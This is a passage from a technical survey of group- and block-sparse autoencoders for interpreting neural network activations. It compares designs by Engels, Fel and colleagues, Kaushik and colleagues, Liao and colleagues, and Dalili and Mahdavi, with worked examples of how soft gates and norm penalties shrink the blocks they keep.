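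Another difficulty is that each latent's group is fixed. When Engels shuffled the vectors of a model trained on synthetic data and then resumed training, the model could not rearrange them into the correct groups. The loss is lower when two related latents share a group, but no gradient gradually moves a latent from one group to another. Engels considered periodically reassigning latents according to how often they were active together, but never tried it. In a small experiment with learned positions in a plane, items that belonged together moved close to each other. When different groups also appeared together by chance, the true groups still formed, but all the items curled into one large ring.

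### Results on GPT-2

The team also trained group SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. At the same sparsity, the group SAEs explained slightly more variance than ReLU SAEs and preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better. The two latents in a group were often active on the same tokens. But the planes Engels inspected showed little interesting two-dimensional structure, and Engels thought clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE might have found the same groups.

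Engels tested both kinds of SAE on the months of the year, where the correct answer was already known. The test used text ending in the name of a month and kept only the 25 latents that responded most strongly. With both kinds of SAE, the reconstruction contained a circle of months. The ordinary latents mostly responded to single months, while many of the grouped latents responded to several neighbouring ones. About half of the 25 grouped latents had their partner among the other 24, far more than expected by chance. The penalty had brought related latents together, but many groups still shared the plane containing this circle, as in the synthetic test.

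Gated and top-k versions of the group SAE did not show the same gain in explained variance, and top-k worked especially badly. The post does not describe how these versions chose their active latents, and the team did not investigate them further. These results are therefore weak evidence against designs that select whole blocks by norm, such as top-k SASA.

Looking back, Engels was unsure how to measure success, since a group of related latents may be a true multi-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional ones. Engels also doubted that a dictionary could list every multi-dimensional feature, because a model may contain many more curved structures than concepts.

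### Groups that span image and text

Two designs from 2026 use the same mixed norm for a different purpose. Each group is the set of values one latent takes on several related inputs, not a subspace, and the latent still has a single decoder row.

The first is for models such as CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. SAEs trained on these vectors often learn some latents that respond only to images and others that respond only to text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, train on matched pairs to avoid this. (The conference version is called *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders*.) If latent i has the value z_i for the image and w_i for its caption, the penalty is

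λ(√(z₁² + w₁²) + … + √(z_c² + w_c²)).

Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan used this arrangement for regressions with several outputs. Here, the two outputs are the image and the caption. If a concept has strength 3 in the image and 4 in the caption, one shared latent adds 5λ to the loss, while two separate latents add 7λ.

In the forward pass, the encoder applies ReLU and then keeps the 32 largest latents, separately for the image and the caption. A latent can therefore be active for one and not the other, so there is no block gate either. A second version also switches off a random set of latents during training, the same set for an image and its caption. This removes whole groups, but at random rather than by their norm.

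Kaushik and colleagues tested how well the codes preserve the match between text and images or music. They classified images by comparing each image's code with the codes of the class names, and did the same for music with CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP. SigLIP 2 is a newer image and text model.

| Task and model | Top-k SAE | Group penalty | Group penalty and mask | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
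| CIFAR-10 images, CLIP | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet images, CLIP | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres, CLAP | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images, SigLIP 2 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 90.6% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet images, SigLIP 2 | 45.1% | 47.7% | 48.1% | 68.6% |

The group penalty helped in every comparison, but much less with SigLIP 2 than with CLIP or CLAP. Even with SigLIP 2, it roughly doubled the number of latents that responded to both images and text, from 3,206 to 6,584 out of 12,288, and more than halved the number that never responded to anything.

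This penalty shrinks the latents that top-k selection keeps, which top-k selection alone would not do. Kaushik and colleagues use λ = 0.05 and scale every input vector to length 1. For a latent perpendicular to the other active ones, their loss is minimized 0.025 below the correct value if the latent is active for only one member of the pair, and 0.018 below if it is equally active for both. If 32 perpendicular latents of equal size reconstruct a vector of length 1, each has a value of about 0.18, so the shrinkage would be roughly 10 to 14%, though they did not measure it.

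### Groups that span an image region

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) works with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images. The model divides an image into patches, and an ordinary SAE latent often responds to scattered patches instead of a whole object. Liao et al. cluster each image's patches into 20 regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. Each group consists of one latent's values on all the patches in one region.

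Their training loss has two extra terms:

- **Group sparsity** adds up the norms of the groups. If four patches of a region each need one latent of strength 1, using the same latent for all four adds 2, while using four different latents adds 4.
- **Exclusive sparsity** adds up a latent's norms over the regions of an image and squares the total. A latent with norm 1 in each of two regions adds 4, while two latents with one region each add only 2 together.

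The activation rule is top-k on single latents, with k = 256 out of 114,688. To avoid shrinkage, Liao and colleagues compute both penalties on binary values, 1 for active and 0 for inactive, so the size of the penalty no longer depends on how strong a latent is. Because binary values have no useful gradient, they pass the gradient through to the original latent as if the conversion had not taken place. If a latent is active on m patches of a region, the group term then pushes each of the m values down by an amount proportional to 1/√m. The vector of these pushes has the same length as under the ordinary group penalty, so the latent is still pulled towards zero, but equally on each patch where it is active. The pull is probably weak in practice, since the SAE explains more than 99% of the variance, and shrinking every reconstruction by 10% would by itself lose about 1%.

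At layer 15, the method raised the average best overlap between latents and regions, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, from 0.516 to 0.594. The number of active latents fell from 256 to between 180 and 215. However, the test regions come from the same clustering procedure as the regions in the training loss, so the test mostly shows that training achieved its goal.

The group term contributed little to this gain. When each term was switched on and off, the overlap was 0.524 with neither term, 0.522 with group sparsity alone, 0.568 with exclusive sparsity alone and 0.555 with both. Exclusive sparsity also made patches in the same region share fewer latents, lowering a consistency score from 0.199 to 0.080. Adding the group term raised the score to 0.153.

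Liao and colleagues also report better agreement between what a latent responds to in images and in text. At layer 15, among latents that respond to both, the share with matching meanings rose from 32.2% to 34.8%. But latents that respond to both fell from 68.1% to 40.4% of all interpretable latents. Multiplying the two shares shows that latents with matching meanings fell from 22% to 14% of all interpretable latents. The same calculation gives a decrease at layers 10 and 20 and a small increase at layer 5.

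### A block gate without a group penalty

Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) used the opposite design earlier, with a block gate but no group penalty, in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*. They put the block soft-threshold in the encoder, where the later Group Lasso featurizer also has its block gate, and train on reconstruction error alone. The encoder and decoder share their weights. The network switches off whole blocks in the forward pass, and copying a row does not lower the loss because the loss contains no block norm.

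Their paper is an early analysis of whether such training converges. It assumes the data come from a true dictionary with few active blocks, the coefficient vector of each active block has a length within fixed limits, different blocks overlap little, and the rows in each block are orthonormal. If training starts close enough to the true dictionary, a single thresholding step finds the right blocks, and gradient descent brings the weights into a neighbourhood of the true ones. Similar proofs for ordinary sparse autoencoders need the stricter condition that every coefficient stays within limits. For example, points on a circle centred at the origin all have the same length, but either coordinate can be close to zero, so they can meet the block condition without meeting the stricter one.

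In a simulation with 500 blocks of two coefficients and three blocks active at a time, the group version identified the active blocks in noisy data, but the ordinary version did not. On images of handwritten digits, Theodosis and colleagues used ten blocks of sixteen coefficients and repeated the thresholding step 15 times instead of encoding in one pass. Clusters of the resulting codes matched the true digits 74.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for ordinary sparse codes.

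These tests measure which blocks are active and which directions the network learns, not whether the blocks have the right length. In the simulation, the threshold was 2 and the true blocks had lengths between 4 and 5, so the gate removed a large part of each one. The simulation allowed the network to compensate by lengthening its rows, but this applies a fixed gain, which can restore only one of those lengths exactly.

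## Soft and hard block gates compared in block-sparse featurizers

Theodosis and colleagues used a soft block gate and Engels's team used a group penalty, but neither used both. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues published a design that has both and compared it with two that select blocks by top-k. They call all three block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), where a featurizer is any method that splits activations into parts. The comparison tests soft and hard gates on the same data, but the designs also differ in their decoders and training losses.

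### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Fel and colleagues start from a model of activations from Bhalla and colleagues. In this model, a network has many factors, each a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface such as a circle or a sphere. Only a few factors are active for a given input, and the activation is the sum of one point from each active factor. Decomposing an activation means finding which factors are active and where each point lies on its manifold. Only the choice of factors should be sparse, because a point on a circle is no less plausible when both of its coordinates are large.

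Fel and colleagues also assume that each manifold fits inside a linear subspace of b dimensions, where b is much smaller than d. This is a stronger condition than the manifold having few dimensions. A helix is a one-dimensional curve but spans three dimensions, and a more winding curve could span hundreds. They expect small subspaces in trained networks because the subspaces of factors that are active together would have to overlap and interfere if they were large. With an orthonormal basis D_g for each subspace, the model becomes the sum of a few blocks z_gD_g, plus noise.

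### From a spike-and-slab prior to a count of blocks

Their Proposition 1 derives a penalty from a spike-and-slab prior. Each block is zero with probability 1 − p (the spike). Otherwise, its coefficient vector is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R (the slab). Let V be the volume of this ball and σ² the variance of Gaussian noise in each dimension of x. A zero block contributes log(1 − p) to the log prior, and a nonzero block contributes log p − log V, whatever its length. For a code with m active blocks, the negative log posterior is therefore, up to a constant,

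‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²) + m · log((1 − p)V/p).

Multiplying by σ² shows that the most probable code minimizes

½‖x − zD‖² + λm, with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p).

This is the penalty on the number of active blocks. With orthonormal rows, its solution is the block hard threshold with cutoff √(2λ). This threshold does not shrink the blocks it keeps, because the slab is flat and the prior therefore does not favour short blocks over long ones. Block sparsity by itself thus gives no reason to shrink. Fel and colleagues note that a Gaussian slab adds a ridge penalty on the active blocks, which would shorten them all by the same percentage. A slab whose density falls exponentially with length adds the group lasso penalty, which would shorten them all by the same amount.

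The penalty depends on block size through V, which grows like R^b. With p = 0.01, σ = 1 and R = 10, the cutoff is 3.9 for a single coefficient, 4.5 for a block of two, 5.6 for a block of four and 8.9 for a block of sixteen. A larger block must explain more of x to be worth activating. The cutoff grows more slowly than under Yuan and Lin's weights √p_g, which would make it four times as large for sixteen coefficients as for one.

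These numbers also depend on the unit of measurement, because the proposition compares a probability (of an exact zero) with a density (per unit of volume). If we measure the same data in a unit ten times as large, σ becomes 0.1, R becomes 1, and the cutoff for a block of sixteen falls from 8.9 to 2.5 in the old unit. A block of pure noise, which typically has length 4 in the old unit, would then pass. We can avoid this by comparing the total posterior probability that the block is active with the probability that it is zero. As long as u lies well inside the ball, this replaces V with V/(2πσ²)^(b/2), where π is now the circle constant, and gives a cutoff of about 7.1 in the old unit, whichever unit we measure in. The penalty is still a fixed amount per block, so the proposition's main conclusion stands, but we should not use its formula for λ to choose block sizes.

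### Three designs

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, so each design approximates it with a single encoder pass. Π_k denotes top-k block selection, sh_θ denotes the block soft-threshold, and β denotes a learned offset. The Frobenius norm ‖D_g‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of D_g.

| Design | Code z | Constraint on the decoder | Sparsity penalty in training |
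|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Π_k(xW + β) | ‖D_g‖_F ≤ 1 for each block | None |
| Grassmannian | Π_k(γxDᵀ) | Orthonormal rows within each block | None |
| Group Lasso | sh_θ(xW + β) | None stated | λ(‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖) |

The Vanilla design learns its encoder W and its decoder D separately. The Grassmannian design uses the decoder to both encode and decode, and learns only one extra number, the gain γ, for the whole dictionary. It is named after the Grassmannian, the space whose points are subspaces. Training lets the rows drift slightly from orthonormality and restores it every 20 steps. The Group Lasso design has a separate encoder and learns one threshold θ_g for each block. All three also use an auxiliary loss that trains the runner-up blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

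None of the designs applies ReLU, so the coefficients can be negative and a single block can cover a full circle around the origin. In Engels's experiments, this took several groups. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that removing the ReLU mattered for every variant. They also conclude that block sparsity itself matters more than how a design implements it.

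### The encoder as one step of a solver

The Group Lasso encoder has the form of a single proximal gradient step. If a group-lasso solver starts at z = 0, the residual is x itself, so the gradient step gives v = ηxDᵀ. The proximal operator then gives

z_g = max(1 − ηλ/‖v_g‖, 0) · v_g.

If we replace ηDᵀ with a learned matrix W and ηλ with a learned threshold θ_g, then add an offset, we get the Group Lasso encoder. Fel and colleagues note this connection and cite Gregor and LeCun, who in 2010 trained networks to approximate sparse coding quickly. As in the earlier two-block example, one such step can leave an unnecessary block active.

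The Grassmannian encoder is likewise the first step of iterative hard thresholding, with γ as the step size. A single step returns a block at γ times its correlation with x, so if γ is below 1, even a hard gate can return blocks that are too short. Suppose four factors of equal strength are active in 128 dimensions, and each has a block of four randomly placed orthonormal rows. Each block also picks up 4/128 of the energy of every other factor. The projections therefore overlap and their sum is too long, so the gain that minimizes the reconstruction error is about 0.85. At that gain, a factor active on its own would come back 15% too short. Unlike the loss from a soft threshold, this shortening is the same percentage for every block, so it preserves the ratio between strong and weak features.

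### Shrinkage from the threshold and from the penalty

In an ordinary group lasso, the penalty produces the threshold, so a block shrinks once. The Group Lasso featurizer applies the threshold in the forward pass and also penalizes the output during training, so a block can shrink twice. The encoder can partly compensate for the threshold, but the penalty still pushes its outputs to be slightly too short.

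The example below separates the two effects using a single feature that has length 3 or 5 equally often, a block with orthonormal rows, and the training loss ‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖. The table gives the lengths that minimize the average loss when the encoder can adjust one gain for the feature.

| Gate | Penalty λ | Length 3 becomes | Length 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Hard | 1 | 2.65 | 4.41 |
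| Soft, θ = 2 | 0 | 2.41 | 5.35 |
| Soft, θ = 2 | 1 | 2.06 | 4.76 |
| Soft, θ = 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The penalty by itself shortens both lengths by 12%. The threshold by itself barely changes the average length but raises the ratio between the lengths from 1.67 to 2.2. In the last row, the threshold equals λ/2, which makes the gate the proximal operator of this loss (the ½ appears because the reconstruction term lacks the usual ½). The encoder then needs no extra gain, and both blocks shorten by 0.5. A design that learns its thresholds could settle at this value if blocks never overlapped. With overlap, it needs higher thresholds to keep unrelated blocks off, which distorts the lengths more.

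Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while the number of active blocks is above a target. This gives them better control over sparsity, but the penalty's average strength then depends on how often it is switched on, so λ alone is not enough to predict how much their blocks shrink.

### Recovering known factors

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on a data set they built from 128 known factors in 128 dimensions. Half of the factors are line segments, and the others are circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. They centred each factor and scaled it to a root-mean-square length of 1. Each data point is the sum of points from four randomly chosen factors. Together the factors need 237 dimensions, so their subspaces must overlap.

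For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the factor was present. They then measured R², the share of variance in the factor's contribution that this block alone reconstructed. The three designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle that was given the active subspaces and fitted them by least squares scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though the test let it combine as many latents as the factor had dimensions.

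Both kinds of gate can therefore find the factors, but R² is a weak test of whether they recover the factors' size. If a block reconstructs a circle of radius 1 as a circle of radius 0.74, with no other error, its R² is 1 − 0.26² = 0.93, which still reaches the bottom of the reported range. The refinement test described earlier for ordinary SAEs would be a better check.

A second team reran the three designs from the released code. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* reports recovery over three training runs on a rebuilt version of the toy data. The team also trained the designs on DINOv3, a vision model, giving each design 1,024 blocks of three directions. Object contrast is the share of the difference between an object's patches and the background that one block reconstructs.

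| Design as released | Gate | R² on toy data | DINOv3 variance explained | Object contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Top-k | 0.968 | 65.2% | 20.9% |
| Grassmannian | Top-k | 0.868 | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Group Lasso | Learned hard cutoff | 0.933 | 64.4% | 21.2% |

The last row reports results for a hard gate, not a soft one. The released Group Lasso code passes a block unchanged if its norm exceeds a learned cutoff, and it penalizes the number of active blocks instead of their norms, so neither the gate nor the penalty shrinks the blocks. Fel and colleagues describe a soft gate in their text, so it is unclear which version produced their published results. The code does allow a cleaner comparison of two hard gates, one that keeps a fixed number of blocks and one that applies a cutoff to each block. On DINOv3 they performed about equally well, although the cutoff gate used 18 blocks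 on average instead of 16.

The Grassmannian design scores lower on the toy data because it must read each block with the same directions it uses to write it, so its encoder cannot cancel the parts of other factors that leak in. For blocks of four random directions, this leakage limits R² to about 0.91, even with the best gain and a gate that always selects the right blocks. The Vanilla encoder can learn different directions that reduce the leakage. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found an even lower mean R² of 0.77 for the Grassmannian design, partly because some factors split across blocks.

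### Repairing SMixAE and MFA

Fel and colleagues also tested two other featurizers with multidimensional units. SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, passes the activation through a leaky ReLU, which scales down negative values, and divides the result among many small encoders called experts. Each expert compresses its share into a short vector, and a top-k rule applied across a whole batch keeps the experts with the longest vectors. SMixAE scored about 0.71 on the toy data. The score rose to about 0.85 when Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU, so that the code could use both signs equally, and selected the top k separately for each data point. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

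The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) has a more basic mismatch with the data. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use it to divide a language model's activation space into regions. Each region k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k whose columns span the main directions of variation around it. The model assumes that every activation comes from exactly one region. To decompose x, it computes the probability R_k(x) that region k produced it, together with coordinates z_k inside that region, and reconstructs x as the sum of

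R_k(x) · (μ_k + W_k z_k)

over all regions. The probabilities add up to 1, so the reconstruction is an average of points from different regions rather than their sum. Suppose that two factors in perpendicular planes contribute (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4). Their sum is (3, 4, 3, 4). If MFA finds both planes and gives each a probability of ½, it returns (1.5, 2, 1.5, 2), which is half as long.

MFA scored about 0.38 on the toy data. If it gave each of the four active factors a probability of ¼ and otherwise reconstructed them perfectly, each would have a quarter of its proper length and an R² of 0.44. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA had learned, chose the k subspaces that best fitted each data point and solved for their coordinates jointly by least squares. This raised recovery to about 0.88, so most of the subspaces were good and the averaging was the main problem. They call this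 decoding step a heuristic because it contradicts the model's assumption of one region per activation.

MFA also shrinks coordinates within a region, but by a different classical mechanism. Its coordinates are posterior means, which are shrunk as in ridge regression. If a region has one direction of variation, with variance 4 and noise variance 1, MFA multiplies the coordinate by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. MFA can still work well for its intended use. Shafran and colleagues trained it with up to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and in most settings its region centres steered the models' output better than SAE features did.

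### Curves and lighting in vision models

Fel and colleagues used the Grassmannian design, with its hard gate, to look for manifolds in real networks. The image classifier InceptionV1 contains neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block with sixteen directions responded to all orientations. As the researchers rotated a curve through a full turn, a simple circle accounted for 59% of the variance in the block's contribution. Components that repeated twice and three times per turn accounted for another 18% and 12%.

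A gate could create such repeating patterns itself. To test this, they replaced everything in the block's input except the simple circle with random noise, and the patterns that repeat two and three times each fell to 0.04% of the variance. They also argue that the gate could not have created the patterns because the block was active at every orientation. Its output was therefore a linear function of its input, and a linear function cannot create new frequencies.

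This argument would fail for a soft gate. Suppose the input traces an ellipse with half-axes of 5 and 3, which contains only the basic frequency. Block soft-thresholding with θ = 2 shortens the ellipse by 40% along its long axis and 67% along its short axis. The output contains a pattern that repeats three times per turn and carries about 1.3% of the variance. This is far less than the 12% in the curve block, but the pattern could be mistaken for a weak feature of the network.

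In DINOv3, the norm of a block carried information about lighting. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the sun around them, and looked for blocks that varied with the light rather than with the object. The norm of one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object at every height of the sun. A soft gate would exaggerate the difference between bright and dim scenes, as it would for the ambiguous weekdays.

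### Describing activations in fewer bits

To compare block sizes on real activations, Fel and colleagues trained all three designs on image patches from the last layer of DINOv3, where each activation has 768 numbers. They varied the block size from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768 and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. They excluded the largest combinations, which left 96 configurations for each design.

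Reconstruction improved whenever any of the three settings increased, so it could not be used to choose the best block size. The researchers therefore asked how many bits a featurizer needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. To choose that accuracy, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and fed them to simple classifiers. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9.

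The description has four parts: the list of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Most of the savings come from the list. Choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes 148 bits. With three directions per block, the equivalent choice in an SAE with the same directions is 48 latents out of 12,288, which takes 449 bits. Larger blocks leave less error but have more coefficients to describe. At R² = 0.8, the total for the Grassmannian design was lowest with blocks of two to four directions. The Vanilla design did best with one to three, and the Group Lasso design tolerated the largest blocks but left more error.

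This measure is less reliable for comparing the designs. It computes the bits for the coefficients from the variance of z_g, not from the variance of the block's contribution z_gD_g. The Vanilla design limits ‖D_g‖_F, so if a block has four perpendicular rows of equal length, each row can be at most ½ long. The block's coefficients must be at least twice as large as in the Grassmannian design to make the same contribution. When the coefficients are well above the allowed error, this adds about one bit per coefficient, or 64 bits for 16 active blocks, without changing what the blocks represent. The extra bits increase with block size, which may partly explain why the Vanilla design seemed to work better with smaller blocks.

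Shrinkage also affects the total, because a shorter code needs fewer bits but the length that the gate removes becomes part of the error. We would expect the Group Lasso design's larger error from a soft gate, but it could also come from blocks that use too few directions.

### How many directions a block uses

A block with sixteen directions may not use all of them. Fel and colleagues measured the variance of each active block's code along its principal axes and summarized these variances in several ways. The stable rank is the sum of the squared variances divided by the square of the largest. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, normalized to sum to 1. Both ranks equal 1 if the block uses a single direction and b if it uses all b of its directions equally. Utilization is the effective rank divided by b.

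The mean stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks of sixteen. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, perhaps because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. The effective rank supports this conclusion less clearly, since at b = 16 the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs had a utilization of about 0.6 to 0.66, or about ten directions.

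The two results are compatible because the stable rank gives weak directions much less weight than the effective rank does. For example, a block with sixteen variances, each 80% of the one before, has a stable rank of 2.8 and an effective rank of 10.7. It has a few strong directions and many weaker ones, with no clear cutoff that would define its dimension. Limiting the block to three directions would lose about half of its variance.

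Utilization fell much faster with block size for the Group Lasso design than for the other designs. At b = 16 it was about 0.17, an effective rank of 2.7. The comparison at b = 16 rests on few models, because the limits that Fel and colleagues set allow only four configurations per design at that block size.

### Convex shrinkage or duplicated directions

Fel and colleagues attribute the low utilization to convex shrinkage, which they believe concentrates each block on a few directions. The block soft-threshold alone gives only limited support for this, because it preserves the direction of every block it keeps. If a feature's length does not depend on its direction, as with a circle or sphere centered at the origin, thresholding reduces the variance along every axis by the same factor and utilization stays the same.

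Thresholding narrows a block whose length varies with direction. For the ellipse with half-axes of 5 and 3, a threshold of 2 raises the ratio of the two variances from 2.8 to 4.6 and lowers utilization from 0.89 to 0.80. The effect would be stronger if the short axis were closer to the threshold. Shrinkage could therefore remove directions that were already weak, but it does not tend to concentrate a feature that is equally strong in all directions.

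The training penalty has such a tendency if the decoder rows can align, through the duplication loophole that appeared in Engels's group SAEs. If the Group Lasso decoder had the same limit as the Vanilla one, ‖D_g‖_F ≤ 1, a block that spread this norm evenly over sixteen perpendicular directions would have four times the penalty of a block that used one direction, and 2.3 times that of a block that used three, for contributions of the same length.

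This explanation fits the pattern across designs because the incentive to use few directions grows with block size and is absent from the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs, which have no penalty on block norms. The explanation also predicts low utilization for features that are equally strong in all directions, where thresholding alone would have no effect.

However, the loophole requires a limit on the decoder's norm, and Fel and colleagues do not state one for Group Lasso. With no limit, training could avoid the penalty by rescaling D, z and the thresholds, without lining up any rows. If the published models used the released code, which has a hard gate and penalizes the number of blocks, neither shrinkage nor duplication could explain the result.

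No ablation separates these possibilities. The Group Lasso and Vanilla designs differ in the gate, the training penalty, whether the number of active blocks is fixed, and possibly the decoder constraint. Two more training runs would help. The first would keep the soft gate and the penalty but make the rows in each block orthonormal, so that they could not duplicate directions. If utilization at b = 16 rose to about 0.6, duplicated directions would be the likely cause of the low utilization. The second would keep the soft gate but train on reconstruction error alone, as Theodosis and colleagues did. If utilization stayed near 0.17, the threshold would be the more likely cause.

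## Subspace-aware autoencoders and the limits of top-k block selection

The Group Lasso featurizer penalizes the norm of each block's code. In 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi proposed the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), which instead penalizes each block's weights and selects blocks with a top-k gate.

### How SASA encodes an activation

SASA handles an activation x in four steps:

1. For each block g, the encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_g to get a short vector u_g = xW_g with b entries. There is no ReLU, so the entries can be negative.
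2. The gate ranks all the blocks by their norms ‖u_g‖.
3. The s blocks with the largest norms keep their values, so z_g = u_g. The gate sets all the others to zero.
4. The decoder adds up the contributions z_gD_g of the active blocks to give the reconstruction x̂.

This is top-k block selection with k = s, so it does not shrink the blocks it keeps. Fel and colleagues use the same gate in two of their featurizers.

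The gate ranks blocks by the norm of their codes, which can give a different order from ranking them by the length of the vectors they contribute. This is because SASA's decoder rows have unit length but need not be perpendicular. For example, suppose a block's two rows are 60 degrees apart. The codes (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have norm 5, so the gate ranks them equally, but the first contributes a vector of length 6.1 and the second one of length 3.6.

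Training minimizes the average of ‖x − x̂‖² plus the penalty

λ(‖W₁D₁‖_* + … + ‖W_G D_G‖_*).

The product W_gD_g maps x directly to the block's contribution to the reconstruction. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so penalizing it acts like a lasso on the directions a block uses and can remove some of them. The penalty depends only on the product, so duplicating a decoder row does not lower it. This removes the incentive that filled Engels's group SAEs with copies.

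### A proportional loss of length

The nuclear norm shrinks blocks, although the gate does not. Dalili and Mahdavi calculate the amount of shrinkage for a single feature whose values are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension d_f.

Suppose one block multiplies every point of the sphere by a gain c. The error has length (1 − c)t, so the squared error is (1 − c)²t². The reconstruction map has d_f singular values equal to c, so its nuclear norm is cd_f. The loss is

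(1 − c)²t² + λcd_f.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives −2(1 − c)t² + λd_f = 0, and therefore

c = 1 − λd_f/(2t²).

For a circle of radius 5 and λ = 2, the gain is 0.92, so the block returns a circle of radius 4.6.

Block soft-thresholding shortens every vector by the same length, but this penalty shortens every vector by the same percentage, because a fixed matrix multiplies every input. Suppose the circle's radius is 3 or 5 equally often. The mean squared length is then 17, which replaces t² in the formula and gives a gain of 0.88. The block returns lengths of 2.65 and 4.41, and dividing by 0.88 restores both. Soft-thresholding at 2 returns lengths of 1 and 3, and no single factor can scale these back to 3 and 5.

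The percentage is the same only within a feature that is equally strong in all directions. If v_i is the mean square of a feature's coordinate along its i-th principal axis, the same calculation gives a separate gain for each axis,

c_i = max(1 − λ/(2v_i), 0).

The map shrinks an ellipse with half-axes of 5 and 3 to a slightly flatter one with half-axes of 4.6 and 2.33, but it keeps straight lines straight and adds no new frequencies. The penalty adapts the number of directions to the feature by removing any axis with v_i below λ/2.

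The penalty also shrinks rare features more, because training averages the squared error over all inputs, while the penalty on a block is the same however seldom the block is active. If a feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs, and its block is active only then, the gain becomes 1 − λd_f/(2pt²). With λ = 0.02, a circle of radius 5 is reconstructed with radius 4.6 if it is present in 1% of inputs, and with radius 1 if it is present in 0.1%. In SASA's main GPT-2 runs, 20 of 4,096 blocks are active at a time, so the average block is active on about 0.5% of tokens. Comparing the sizes of common and rare features therefore requires correcting each block's gain first.

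### Theorem 3 and its limits

Dalili and Mahdavi use the same single-feature model to prove that SASA's loss is lowest when a single block represents the feature. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the gate keeps one block, that each block has at least d_f coordinates, and that λ lies between 0 and t²/d_f. At every global minimum of the average loss, almost every value of the feature then goes to the same block, and that block's reconstruction map spans exactly the feature's subspace. Within this range of λ, the gain is above ½.

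Suppose two blocks split the circle of radius 5, each handling the points closer to one of the two axes. Each block still receives points that vary in both directions, so it needs a map for the whole plane. With λ = 2 and the best maps, the loss is 6.92 for two blocks and 3.84 for one. The single block is better because of the nuclear norm penalty rather than the gate, since without the penalty both arrangements reconstruct the circle perfectly and have zero loss.

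The theorem covers one feature at a time, and only at the minimum of the average loss over the whole distribution. It does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches this minimum, or that the encoder picks the right blocks when several features overlap in one activation. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the question of block selection to later work. For a known dictionary with little overlap, block orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right blocks step by step, but SASA replaces that search with a single learned pass.

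They also argue that a subspace needs less training data than a dictionary that splits a feature over many directions. Their bounds do not establish this for features with few dimensions. By their sufficient condition, about 530,000 samples are enough to estimate a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions to within 10% of the circle's radius with 95% confidence. Covering the circle to the same accuracy takes 16 single directions, and their lower bound for seeing each direction at least once is 86 samples. Because 530,000 is an upper bound on the samples needed and 86 is a lower bound, the subspace could still need fewer. The argument is stronger for features with many dimensions, because the number of directions needed grows exponentially with dimension.

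### Synthetic features with up to sixteen dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of too tight a cap on single latents, using synthetic activations built from 256 features with 1 to 16 dimensions each. Four features were active at a time. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used about 32 latents to represent a typical 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active latents, or eight per active feature, it spread the feature over 647 latents and recovered 47% of its variance. SASA, with four active blocks of eight directions each, used about two blocks for the feature and recovered 83%.

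At the same budget, SASA recovered 91.6% of the variance of one-dimensional features, compared with 99.6% for the TopK SAE. A block of eight directions uses a quarter of the budget even if the feature needs only one direction.

A second experiment tested the nuclear norm penalty in isolation, using blocks of ten directions and features with one to eight dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi define a block's effective rank as the number of the map's singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty lowered this rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty had the intended effect, but a one-dimensional feature still took up about four directions.

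### The comparison on GPT-2

For the main comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three ordinary kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, with three random seeds each. The ordinary SAEs were TopK, BatchTopK, which caps the number of active coefficients across a batch, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Every model had 24,576 decoder rows and about 120 active coefficients per token, and was trained on 300 million tokens. In SASA, the active coefficients were grouped into 20 blocks of six.

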